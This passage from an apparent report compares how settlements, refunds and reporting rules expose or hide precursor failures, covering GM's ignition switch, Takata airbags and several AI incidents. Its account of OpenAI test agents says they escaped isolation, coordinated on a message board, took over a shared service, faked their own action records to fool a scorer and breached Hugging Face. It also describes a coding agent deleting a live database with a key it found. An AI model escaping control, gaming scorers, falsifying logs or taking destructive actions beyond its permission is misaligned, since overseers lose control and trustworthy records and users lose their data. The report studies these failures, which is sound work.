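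4. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each one against the logarithm of *S*, the fraction of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, gives reasons to expect these points to lie close to a straight line.
5. Fit the line, log *S* = *a* × score + *b*, and extend it to *S* = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of requests that the model will receive after release. The score at that point is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Converting it back into a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of the *n* requests.

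Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In powers of ten, the chance has risen from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The straight line implies that each further tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then have a chance of about 0.2 per cent, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

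Jones and colleagues tried this with 100,000 machine-written requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The largest forecasts covered 900 times as many requests as the smallest test.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 per cent describe the same forecasts, the rest must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

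Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions, depending on the developer's instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. They warn that answers to such questions may not reflect what the model would do in more open situations.

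All these forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of request that the developer tested. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how badly the method can do when they don't. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no way of extrapolating from the test will help, just as none helps when a large failure has no smaller version.

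They also found the problem in practice. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, for all eleven models they tested. They propose training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead makes a deliberately unsafe version of the model, so that harmful answers come up often enough to study, and then corrects for the difference between the two versions. This estimates the chance that a particular request will produce a harmful answer, but only for requests that somebody has already thought of.

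None of these methods uses records of compensated errors. They need access to the model, and they predict how often a behaviour will occur but not how much harm it will do. Customer complaints could supplement the tests by showing which kinds of request people send that the developer never thought to try.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the agents could do. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. They got out and set up a shared message board, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

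Researchers from the nonprofit evaluator METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, though no person had told them to. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, and in particular get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. The break-in counts as a serious failure because OpenAI lost control of the agents.

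Smaller events of the same kind had been happening for two months. The dates in this table come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent that could not open the files its task needed tried to get around the block on internet access, and failed | OpenAI names nobody |
| 12 May | An agent left a note in a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI names nobody |
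| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and some wrote files to Hugging Face through accounts that were not theirs | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test could continue |
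| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage | Incident responders found the takeover and began repairs |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July |

The June takeover was arguably a serious failure already, since it was also a loss of control. The smaller incidents in May pass the test for a precursor. On 8 May the task was a spreadsheet that depended on online files the agent could not reach, and on 12 May the task needed a protein database that was missing. In July the tasks were hacking exercises, many of which may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93 per cent of the exercises that came up on the message board were among those 198. Each time, agents could not complete the task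 in the intended way, kept trying, and turned to the shared service because it was one of the few things they could reach.

OpenAI's repair in early July dealt with a narrower cause. The company blocked the route the agents had used to take over the service, rebuilt the service, and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. The rebuild had also cleared the agents' message board, though OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage. The repair probably fixed the intended flaw, but the agents were still inclined to look for others.

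When OpenAI later searched its training records, it found a possible source of some of that inclination. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, which the interface did not allow. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward for success. Setting a timestamp the wrong way is a very minor error, but OpenAI found that this sort of behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the break-in, and that rewards like this one can reinforce it.

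Someone who only counted violations could have missed the trend. During the same training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, while the rate of more serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply.

People at OpenAI had seen the forbidden internet access and the message board well before the break-in. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know the message board existed or grasp what it meant. The reporting share was well above zero for the company as a whole but close to zero for the people with the authority to connect the events. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

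A law requiring firms to disclose refunds would have captured none of this, because no customer had lost money and the model mainly responsible had no customers. Complaints about OpenAI's products would also have been a poor guide. In preliminary experiments, the company found that the instructions and software around one of its products can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1 per cent of its level in a research setting.

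Disclosing the events of May might have helped Hugging Face, since agents had already written to accounts on its platform. It might also have helped other developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. To judge how well they predicted larger errors, we would need to know how many similar events had no larger error after them, and we can't get that number from a list of known cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but it includes only those that somebody noticed and documented.

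The scale of the attack was also new. METR believes the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, and nothing in May resembled hundreds of agents dividing up an attack. The early events pointed to the kind of failure to come but gave little idea of its size. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

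More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the break-in began quickly joined it. Such consistent behaviour is closer to bias than to variance, the random slips that Hägele and colleagues expect, and it should be easier to find by testing copies of the model in advance.

That will work only if the records of such tests are accurate, and the agents had begun to tamper with theirs. Agents had faked some of the entries recording their own actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined. The cases it found were all small trials, and the agents' written reasoning shows that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, with no sign that they were trying to fool people. Still, if agents get better at this, a developer that counts violations from transcripts will catch a smaller share of them, and could mistake the lower count for better behaviour.

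A forecaster would also want to know whether the behaviour developed gradually or appeared all at once. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants outside researchers to examine after such incidents. OpenAI's training data show a gradual rise, which would leave time for a warning. But METR's investigation did not cover training, so the evidence for that rise comes only from OpenAI.

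## How compensation can hide a defect and how it can expose one

The early events behind the Hugging Face break-in gave no customer a claim against OpenAI. Carmakers do face claims over faulty products, and they usually settle them. Defects in General Motors' ignition switches and Takata's airbags killed people in the United States while manufacturers were settling claims over the same defects. Prosecutors, reporters and safety campaigners have since worked out much of who knew what, so we can check what the payments hid and from whom.

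### What a confidential settlement seals

An American court can order both sides in a lawsuit to keep secret the documents they exchange before trial, and the two sides can also sign a confidentiality agreement. Daughety and Reinganum explain in *Secrecy and Safety* (2005) that these orders and agreements can cover everything from the first document to the sum paid. Anyone who breaks the secrecy risks punishment for contempt of court or damages for breach of contract. Lawyers call the practice routine in cases about defective products.

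A settlement hides evidence of a defect from other injured customers, other firms, and any regulator that has no separate right to see it. The firm as a whole still has that evidence in its own files.

A company and an injured customer can agree to keep a settlement secret without a lawsuit. In September 2013 another car hit Damian Fernandez's Dodge in Florida, and a metal shard from the airbag sliced open his leg. He reached an agreement with Chrysler ten months later without suing, according to a Bloomberg News article republished by Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine. His lawyer could not disclose the terms. State laws against secret settlements generally don't cover agreements like this one, because no court sees them.

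Defendants have a reason to want secrecy, since it stops people hurt by the same product from finding one another and sharing evidence. Or they may want to hide only the amount. Erik Gordon, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Bloomberg that carmakers may fear other claimants' lawyers will use a published figure to demand more.

The injured person can profit from secrecy too. Daughety and Reinganum (2002), in *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining*, point out that an early claimant can charge the defendant for controlling what later claimants learn. Suppose publicity about one claim would help nine other people win $50,000 each. The defendant would pay up to $450,000 extra to prevent that publicity, and the first claimant can bargain for a share of that amount, so both gain at the expense of the other nine.

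Defenders of confidentiality argue that shared evidence encourages nuisance suits, that some documents contain trade secrets or medical details, and that many cases would not settle without confidentiality. Critics reply that injured people never find out they have a case, and that the product keeps hurting others. Both sides describe real effects, so it helps to have a model of how they combine.

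### A model of secrecy and safety

*Secrecy and Safety* describes a firm with no competitors that sells a product over two periods.

1. The firm pays *t* for a production technology. The technology's safety, *θ*, is the probability that a customer uses the product without harm. Nobody knows *θ* yet, but everyone knows the average for such technologies, *μ*.
2. *N* customers buy the product. Some suffer an injury worth *δ* and complain. Only the firm hears all the complaints, so only the firm can work out *θ*.
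3. An injured customer can prove what caused the injury with probability *λ*, and then receives a settlement. Secrecy lowers *λ*, because victims cannot share evidence.
4. The firm keeps its technology or pays *t* again for a new one of unknown safety.
5. The firm sells to *N* new customers. If its settlements are open, they know *θ* for a technology it has kept. If its settlements are secret, they must guess *θ* from the price.

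Replacing the technology is expected to prevent *N*(*μ* − *θ*) injuries. Each injury costs *L* = *δ* + *λK* in total, where *K* is what the two sides together spend on negotiating a settlement. The firm therefore replaces its technology when

*θ* < *μ* − *t*/(*NL*).

Secrecy lowers *λ* and so lowers *L*, and the firm keeps technology that it would have replaced under openness.

In a worked example, a firm has 1,000 customers, and a new technology costs it $500,000. Technologies are safe for 90 per cent of customers on average, and each injury does $10,000 of harm. Settling a case costs the victim $3,000 and the firm $1,000. Victims can prove their case three times in four under openness and one time in four under secrecy. *L*, the harm from an injury plus the expected cost of settling, is then $13,000 under openness and $11,000 under secrecy. The open firm therefore replaces any technology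 that injures more than 13.8 per cent of customers, while the secretive firm tolerates up to 14.5 per cent.

The two are close even though the secretive firm pays a third as many victims, because customers in the model expect to bear some losses themselves and pay less for the product accordingly. Either way, the firm bears the whole *δ*, through settlements or through a lower price. Only the cost of negotiating differs. If *K* were zero, as it nearly is when a computer issues a refund, both firms would replace their technology at the same point.

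Secrecy also reduces safety through its effect on prices. A firm that knows its product is safe wants to charge more for it, but customers can't check that it's safe, and a firm with a dangerous product could charge the same high price. Customers therefore buy less often when the price is high. As a result, safe products sell less than they should, which lowers the average safety of what people buy. This happens even if secrecy doesn't weaken victims' cases. Average safety can fall from the first period to the second, even though the firm has had the chance to replace bad technology.

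### Where the model's result weakens or fails

In this model, lower safety does not necessarily leave customers worse off. If the only people at risk are those who buy the product, the firm takes every cost into account when it decides whether to replace its technology. Secrecy can then benefit both sides by saving on negotiation. If secrecy does not weaken victims' cases, though, the firm would rather be open, because wary customers buy less. It would even pay an auditor to prove its openness. General Electric once similarly hired accountants to show that it was giving no secret discounts on turbines. A firm is more likely to prefer secrecy when secrecy greatly weakens the cases against it.

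A bystander, such as a pedestrian hit by a defective car, never agreed to a lower price in return for the risk, so the firm ignores the part of the bystander's loss that it doesn't have to pay. It therefore keeps bad technology too long, with or without secrecy. Pedestrians can be safer under secrecy, though, because wary customers buy fewer cars.

The most doubtful assumption is that customers know about the secrecy and adjust what they pay. If they never think about it, the firm loses only what it pays out, which in the example averages $2,750 per injury under secrecy. It would then keep a technology that hurt up to 28 per cent of its customers. Daughety and Reinganum thought in 2005 that most consumers were only beginning to learn how common secret settlements were, so the modest gap in the first calculation may be much too small.

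Their model also treats the firm as a single decision-maker, so whoever decides whether to replace the technology has an accurate total of the complaints. General Motors received many complaints but took about ten years to add them up.

### The General Motors ignition switch

From 2002, GM sold small cars whose ignition key turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee could move the switch out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine, cut off the power steering and power brakes, and disabled the airbags. GM admitted this and most of what follows in a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), when it agreed to forfeit $900 million. GM acknowledged 15 deaths. Jennings and Trautman, in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, put the number at more than 100.

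Drivers reported stalls almost as soon as the cars went on sale, and GM covered some of these minor losses by buying cars back. In 2005 it sent dealers a bulletin telling them to offer a key insert to customers who complained. About 430 customers received one. A manager kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin to avoid attracting attention from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. GM also rejected a better key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

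The stalls were precursors, because if the switch slipped in the same way just before a collision, the airbags would not inflate. But the engineers deciding what to do had not realised that the switch controlled the airbags' power, and they treated the stalls as an inconvenience. They had the reports but thought that *q*, the chance of a serious outcome in the earlier formula, was close to zero.

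In April 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stiffer one without changing its part number, which hid the defect from GM's own investigators. When they measured switches at a salvage yard in 2012, they found that later cars were safer but could not understand why. When asked, the engineer said he had made no relevant change. GM kept looking for an explanation before it would recall the older cars.

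The people who handled claims did better than the engineers. From 2007 an airbag specialist who worked with GM's lawyers tracked crashes in which airbags had failed to inflate. By early 2011 some lawyers had noticed that several claims involved an "anomaly" in the ignition switch. One concerned a nursing student who had died in Tennessee. GM settled that case three months after its lawyers saw a risk of punitive damages, which is extra money awarded to punish a defendant. The lawyer in charge of airbag claims worried that the safety investigators were neglecting the problem, and legal staff took the unusual step of calling a meeting with them. Eight months later, when little had happened, he called another. Two weeks after that, engineers visited a salvage yard and measured the switches with scales made for weighing fish, which came from a local bait shop.

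Much of what the public later learned came from a lawsuit over the death of Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse whose car spun into another on a wet road in Georgia in 2010. The police at first thought she had been driving too fast. Her parents hired a lawyer, Lance Cooper, because the other driver was making a claim against them, according to the Associated Press' *Georgia lawsuit still causing trouble for GM* (2014). Cooper sued GM and used the court's power to obtain its documents. In April 2013 he questioned the switch's designer under oath and showed him X-rays of an early switch and a later one, whose internal parts were visibly different. The designer denied knowing of any change. The next day the designer took two switches apart and saw that the parts had been changed.

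GM's outside lawyers warned that a jury would probably find the switch dangerous, and the company settled with the Meltons for $5 million at the end of August 2013. In February 2014 it announced a recall of about 700,000 cars, which it then expanded to more than two million. The family later sued again, accusing GM of hiding evidence and hoping for a trial that would show what the company had known. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that this second suit also ended in a confidential settlement.

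So GM fought the case long enough for it to expose the defect, then settled before a jury could hear it. Campaigners such as Bennett, in *The Human Toll of Court Secrecy*, say the public would have known of the problem years earlier if courts had kept the records of earlier settled cases open. That is plausible for some of the evidence. Cooper and the lawyers for a woman injured in Virginia both built their cases partly on the 2005 bulletin, and open records might have let them find it, and each other, sooner. But GM's lawyers would probably still have used legal privilege to keep their engineers' advice about the Tennessee crash secret. And the delay for which prosecutors charged GM had little to do with settlements. Some of GM's staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags. The law gave the company five working days to report a safety defect to NHTSA, and GM took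 about 20 months.

The claims had also failed to reach GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, who told the Senate that he first heard of the defect in February 2014 (Millikin (2014), in *Testimony of Michael P. Millikin*). ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, describes how committees of lawyers, supported by engineers and claims staff, had been deciding which cases to settle. They could close a claim without anyone resolving the engineering question behind it. Millikin responded by having every case involving a death or serious injury brought to him before settlement or trial, with attention to any open engineering issue. The rule is sensible, but it would not bring him claims that involve only minor damage.

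### Takata's airbags

Takata supplied airbags to at least ten carmakers. Some of the airbags burst when they inflated and sprayed the driver with metal. By late 2014, reporters had linked the defect to four deaths in the United States, and carmakers had recalled more than seven million vehicles over it, though its exact cause was still unclear.

Bloomberg's reporters reviewed a dozen lawsuits. Five had settled before any information could come out in court, and none had gone to trial. Kristy Williams was waiting at a red light in Georgia when her airbag went off without a collision and cut an artery in her neck. She sued in May 2010 and settled in January 2011. Gurjit Rathore died after a mail truck hit her car, and her family settled for $3 million in January 2013. Their lawyer would not discuss it because he had signed a confidentiality agreement.

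Recalls had been under way for years, so the public knew that some of the airbags were dangerous. But as with Air Canada's chatbot, it didn't know the cause. To judge whether her own car is safe, a driver needs to know whether humidity, age or a bad production batch makes an airbag burst. We can't be sure that the lawsuits would have revealed this, but documents and testimony like those Cooper obtained from GM might have.

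Settlements may also remove the most useful cases first. "The clearer the defect is, the more likely they are to settle," Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, told Bloomberg. If he is right, juries disproportionately hear the doubtful cases, where a driver's mistake may be to blame. Judging the airbags from trials alone would then be misleading, however many trials there were. The formula for missing reports assumes the same reporting share for every kind of occurrence, but here the share would be lowest for the occurrences that reveal the most.

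The expense of suing also kept minor injuries out of court. Cooper estimated that it can cost a law firm $250,000 or more to take on a defective-product case. Many of the airbag injuries were too minor to justify that expense, whether or not the carmaker made an offer. A ban on confidential settlements would not have made those cases any more visible.

Takata was in a better position to notice the defect than the public or the carmakers. When a driver sued Mazda, Takata led the defense, and it paid the Rathore settlement. A supplier that helps pay claims hears about injuries in every brand of car it supplies, even when the carmakers don't share information with each other. The developer of an AI model would learn of its business customers' settlements in the same way only if its contracts required it to defend or pay the claims.

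### What carmakers must tell the regulator

Congress had already tried to deal with this problem by passing a law on early warning reporting after the 2000 recall of Firestone tyres linked to 200 deaths. Every quarter, carmakers must send NHTSA data on deaths and injuries that people blame on their vehicles, and on property damage claims, warranty repairs and complaints. The duty to report arises when a claim comes in, so a firm must report the claim even if it later settles it in secret.

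The quarterly reports contain only summaries. If one looks worrying, NHTSA can send the carmaker a "death inquiry" asking for the records behind it. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, traced this process for a crash that killed two teenagers in a Chevrolet Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006. GM included the crash in the summary it filed in January 2007. NHTSA sent a death inquiry on 4 May, and GM answered on 11 June. A police officer had already written that the ignition switch seemed to have been in the "accessory" position and to have stopped the airbags from inflating. So less than a year after the crash, the regulator had asked for the records of a case that an outsider had correctly explained, but the recall came more than six years later.

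The Center counted 2,039 death and injury reports that GM had filed on the cars it eventually recalled, though many of those crashes will have had other causes. Between 2004 and 2007, GM filed 19 death reports that listed components likely to be involved in an ignition-switch failure, and NHTSA asked for the records behind 17 of them, so secret settlements did not keep these deaths from the regulator. Bennett reports that House committee staff concluded NHTSA had all the information it needed but failed to put it together. A federal audit later examined how NHTSA had used the data.

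The regulator's questions did have one useful effect. In the spring of 2007, NHTSA asked GM about the large number of complaints that airbags in Cobalts and Saturn Ions had not inflated, and GM's airbag specialist started tracking the crashes as a result. A firm can therefore end up learning from the reports it sends to a government office.

All this depends on firms reporting honestly and completely. During the Takata recalls, the Center for Auto Safety accused Honda of leaving at least two fatal accidents out of its early warning reports. Honda asked an outside firm to audit its reporting, and NHTSA later took action against Honda over death and injury claims it had not reported. For a regulator that looks for trends, missing claims are a more serious problem than secret settlements because the regulator has no reason to suspect they exist. GM's bulletin shows a subtler way to defeat the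 system. It technically told dealers about the problem, but someone searching it for "stall" would have found nothing.

### The case that liability makes firms keep count

An opponent of mandatory disclosure can accept everything above and still argue that compensation is the best warning system we have. A firm that owes nothing for its errors can blame the customer and dismiss the complaint, but one that must pay needs to know who was hurt, what went wrong and how much it cost. Somebody has to approve each payment, and somebody else will ask why if the total rises.

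The GM case supports this argument better than campaigners usually admit. The company's lawyers saw the pattern in the airbag claims and pressed the safety investigators to act. The Georgia case began with a claim by the other driver. Without that claim, the Meltons might never have hired a lawyer, and the police's first guess about speeding might have stood. Jennings and Trautman describe the opposite situation in the 1960s, when GM faced more than 100 lawsuits over crashes in its Corvair. The company blamed "the nut behind the wheel", and at least two juries agreed. When a firm wins that way, it pays no damages and has little reason to look at the car again.

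The incentive can also be much larger than the payment for a small error. Take the earlier example of a fault that does $10 million of damage once in every 300 occurrences. A firm that expected to pay for that damage would treat each occurrence as a loss of about $33,000, even if it settled most of them with a $5 refund, and would investigate without being legally required to.

Insurers can also spot defects shared by firms that know nothing of each other's errors. An insurer that covered fifty airlines could notice that twelve of them had paid for the same chatbot mistake, and could charge them more for cover until they fixed it. Heinrich, who worked at the insurer Travelers, could similarly compare accidents at many employers.

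The argument works only if the firm recognises that its small errors could have been large ones. GM's engineers did not, so they weighed a fix that cost less than a dollar a car against what they took to be a nuisance. The firm must also have to pay for serious failures when they happen. GM went bankrupt in 2009, and the reorganised company was shielded from claims over crashes before July of that year. Victims of those crashes had to claim against a leftover company with few assets. A small AI firm whose software did $10 million of damage might close rather than pay, in which case it has no financial reason to treat a $5 error as a $33,000 one.

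GM's lawyers were right about the pattern, but the company first responded to the threat of a large verdict by settling. Liability gives a firm a strong reason to count its errors but only sometimes a reason to fix them, because the firm can also reduce what it expects to pay by settling, which keeps the evidence away from juries and is often quicker than repairing the product.

Insurers also rarely hear of an error that a firm settles with a $40 refund, because most policies leave the firm to pay the first part of any loss itself. Travelers had the same difficulty with accidents that injured nobody. An insurer that does spot a pattern has a commercial reason to keep it from rivals, who could use it to set their own prices.

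### Who learns from each mechanism

The table sets out what the firm's engineers, other firms, the regulator and the public can usually expect to learn.

| Mechanism | The firm's engineers | Other firms | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential settlement | The defect, if lawyers or claims staff tell them | Nothing, except a supplier that helps to defend or pay the claim | The claim, if the law requires a report | At most, that somebody sued |
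| Quiet fix | The defect, for those who made the change | Nothing, except a supplier that makes the part | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Lawsuit that the firm fights | What the other side's experts find | Whatever the court leaves unsealed | Whatever the court leaves unsealed | Whatever the court leaves unsealed |
| Early warning report | A pattern, if the regulator asks about it | Little | A summary, with records on request | Some of the summaries |
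| Insurance claim | A higher premium, perhaps with a reason | Perhaps a higher premium | Usually nothing | Nothing |

The second premise of the argument for disclosure, that absorption hides small failures from people who could learn from them, is therefore strongest for the public and other firms. It is weak for a regulator that receives claims data by law, since NHTSA had GM's settled claims in its files all along. Whether it holds for the firm's engineers depends on how the firm is organised. The quiet change to the switch misled GM's investigators more than any settlement did, because the settlements left files that the lawyers could compare.

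The car cases also involve deaths, injuries and sums large enough to interest a lawyer. A customer who gets $40 back from a chatbot's operator has no lawyer, signs no confidentiality agreement and rarely involves an insurer, so no one outside the firm has collected evidence that would need to be sealed.

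## How AI errors are paid for and repaired today

There is no public count of the refunds, credits, chargebacks or insurance claims that AI errors cause. Many wrong purchases by AI agents will probably end in a chargeback, in which the customer's bank reverses a card payment after a complaint. Chargeflow, which sells software for fighting chargebacks, found no public source that gives a dispute rate for AI agents' orders (*AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, 2026).

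*Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) describes an attempt to estimate the wider cost of AI errors. Alfi and Cone's firm, Oxford Economics, reviewed published reports on AI in American finance and searched the filings that listed companies must make to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies have to discuss AI risks in those filings, but they tend to do so in general terms that reveal little about how often anything goes wrong. The project produced a scheme for classifying incidents instead of a total cost.

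The nearest thing to a count of AI-related losses is a survey of the insurance industry. Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026) reports that one in five respondents had a client with an AI-related loss in the past year. This figure can't be converted into a loss rate, because one respondent may have ten clients and another a thousand. The survey also leaves out losses too small for clients to mention to an insurer.

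AI agents may not have made many purchases yet. In April 2026 Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been "as many press releases" about shopping by agents as there had been transactions. Most of what we know about how firms deal with AI errors therefore comes from individual cases.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test copy of the company's systems. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The agent found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single command,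 which deleted the volume and the live database on it in nine seconds.

The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so he spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday Railway restored the data from its own backups. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once he had got in touch with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). PocketOS and its customers lost time, and neither Crane's post nor Railway's account mentions compensation.

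Railway published its explanation, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the Tuesday. Abdelwahab writes that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but there was no delay when a program sent the same command through an older interface. Railway has since added the delay to that interface and applied it to backups too. The key the agent found also had the widest access of any that Railway issues. Crane had complained that Railway offered nothing narrower. Abdelwahab says narrower keys were available, but concedes that the set-up page made the widest one the easiest to choose.

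Another hosting company could learn a lot from this, but a maker of coding agents would learn much less, because nobody has explained why the agent deleted anything. Crane published a "confession" in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. But a model's explanation of its own behaviour is more text generated by the model, and it may not describe what led to the command. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Leib's article includes no reply from either.

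Press reports disagreed about who makes Cursor, the tool involved. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates it, while Leib called it Railway's. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case is based on press reports.

### An earlier deletion at Railway

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost live data through the same command. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported on Railway's support forum having removed the wrong volume while trying to remove a duplicate. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour delay covered only deletions made through the website. Nobody posted again, and Railway's software marked the thread "solved" some weeks later.

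This passes the test for a precursor. The hazard is the permanent loss of a business's data, and the cause is a command that takes effect immediately. Only the owner of the volume and the sender of the command, whether a person or an agent, have to change. Crane says that when he told Cooper what had happened to PocketOS, Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Cooper may have meant only that an agent shouldn't have been able to do it, since he added that Railway had tests for this. But his support staff had already explained to a customer how it was possible.

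Anyone could read the thread about the earlier deletion, which no refund or settlement had hidden, and Railway's documentation warned that the command was permanent. Crane had no reason to look for either, and the people at Railway who could have added a delay apparently didn't treat one customer's mistake as a reason to hurry. Cooper told ABC News that the improvements under discussion with Crane were already in development. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that publishing small errors is enough to prevent larger ones.

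The publicity about PocketOS helped customers learn that Railway kept its own backups. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had emptied a database by mistake cited Railway's post and asked for the same kind of recovery. Railway answered that its backups protected against deletion of a whole volume, which was a different problem.

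Railway's post is also the closest example here of a vendor explaining a fault after correcting it. The fix wasn't quiet, though, because Crane had already made the deletion famous. Vendors' accounts of quiet fixes are hard to find, presumably because a vendor gains little by writing about one that worked.

### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind its penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. On 22 August a journalist wrote to the department on behalf of a welfare academic who had found errors in the references. According to emails and letters that the department released under freedom of information law, the report cited two works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton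 Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed.

On 8 September the department demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, or about 22 per cent of the contract. According to its letter, Deloitte had told the Department of Finance six days earlier that its staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte had apologised to DEWR but had not told it that AI was responsible.

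The public learned much less at first. When DEWR posted a corrected report in October, its notice mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" (DEWR, 2025). Deloitte had also corrected the summary of the court case and added a disclosure about AI. But the disclosure was about a different tool, which the department had approved for analysing computer code, so it would have misled readers about the cause of the errors.

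Officials disclosed little more. A press report reproduced in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) says that a department spokesman would not reveal the size of the refund or say whether the department thought AI had caused the errors. By then the department had known of Deloitte's admission for weeks. The sum came out at a Senate hearing on 8 October, according to Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from a party that wanted a full refund. Finance officials told the hearing that they had first heard of the errors from the media. A week later Deloitte's chief executive apologised in a letter (Deloitte, 2025), which admitted that staff had not followed the firm's review processes but did not mention AI.

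The refund didn't keep the errors from the public, because the journalist had found them before anybody discussed repayment. It also did little to reveal the cause. Other consultancies can learn from the letters to check any citation an AI tool has completed, but the letters are available only because the client was a government department, and so subject to freedom of information law. If Deloitte had written the report for a bank, few academics would have seen the footnotes.

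DEWR had to correct the report again. According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the version now on its website dates from 3 February 2026.

### A mistaken payment of $250,000

Even specialists tend to use invented examples when they discuss agents that buy the wrong thing. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a hypothetical agent that books a flight exactly as instructed, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck their bags.

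Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee built a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde in February 2026, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Within three days of starting, the bot tried to send a stranger on X a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent everything it had, which the bot reported was about $250,000.

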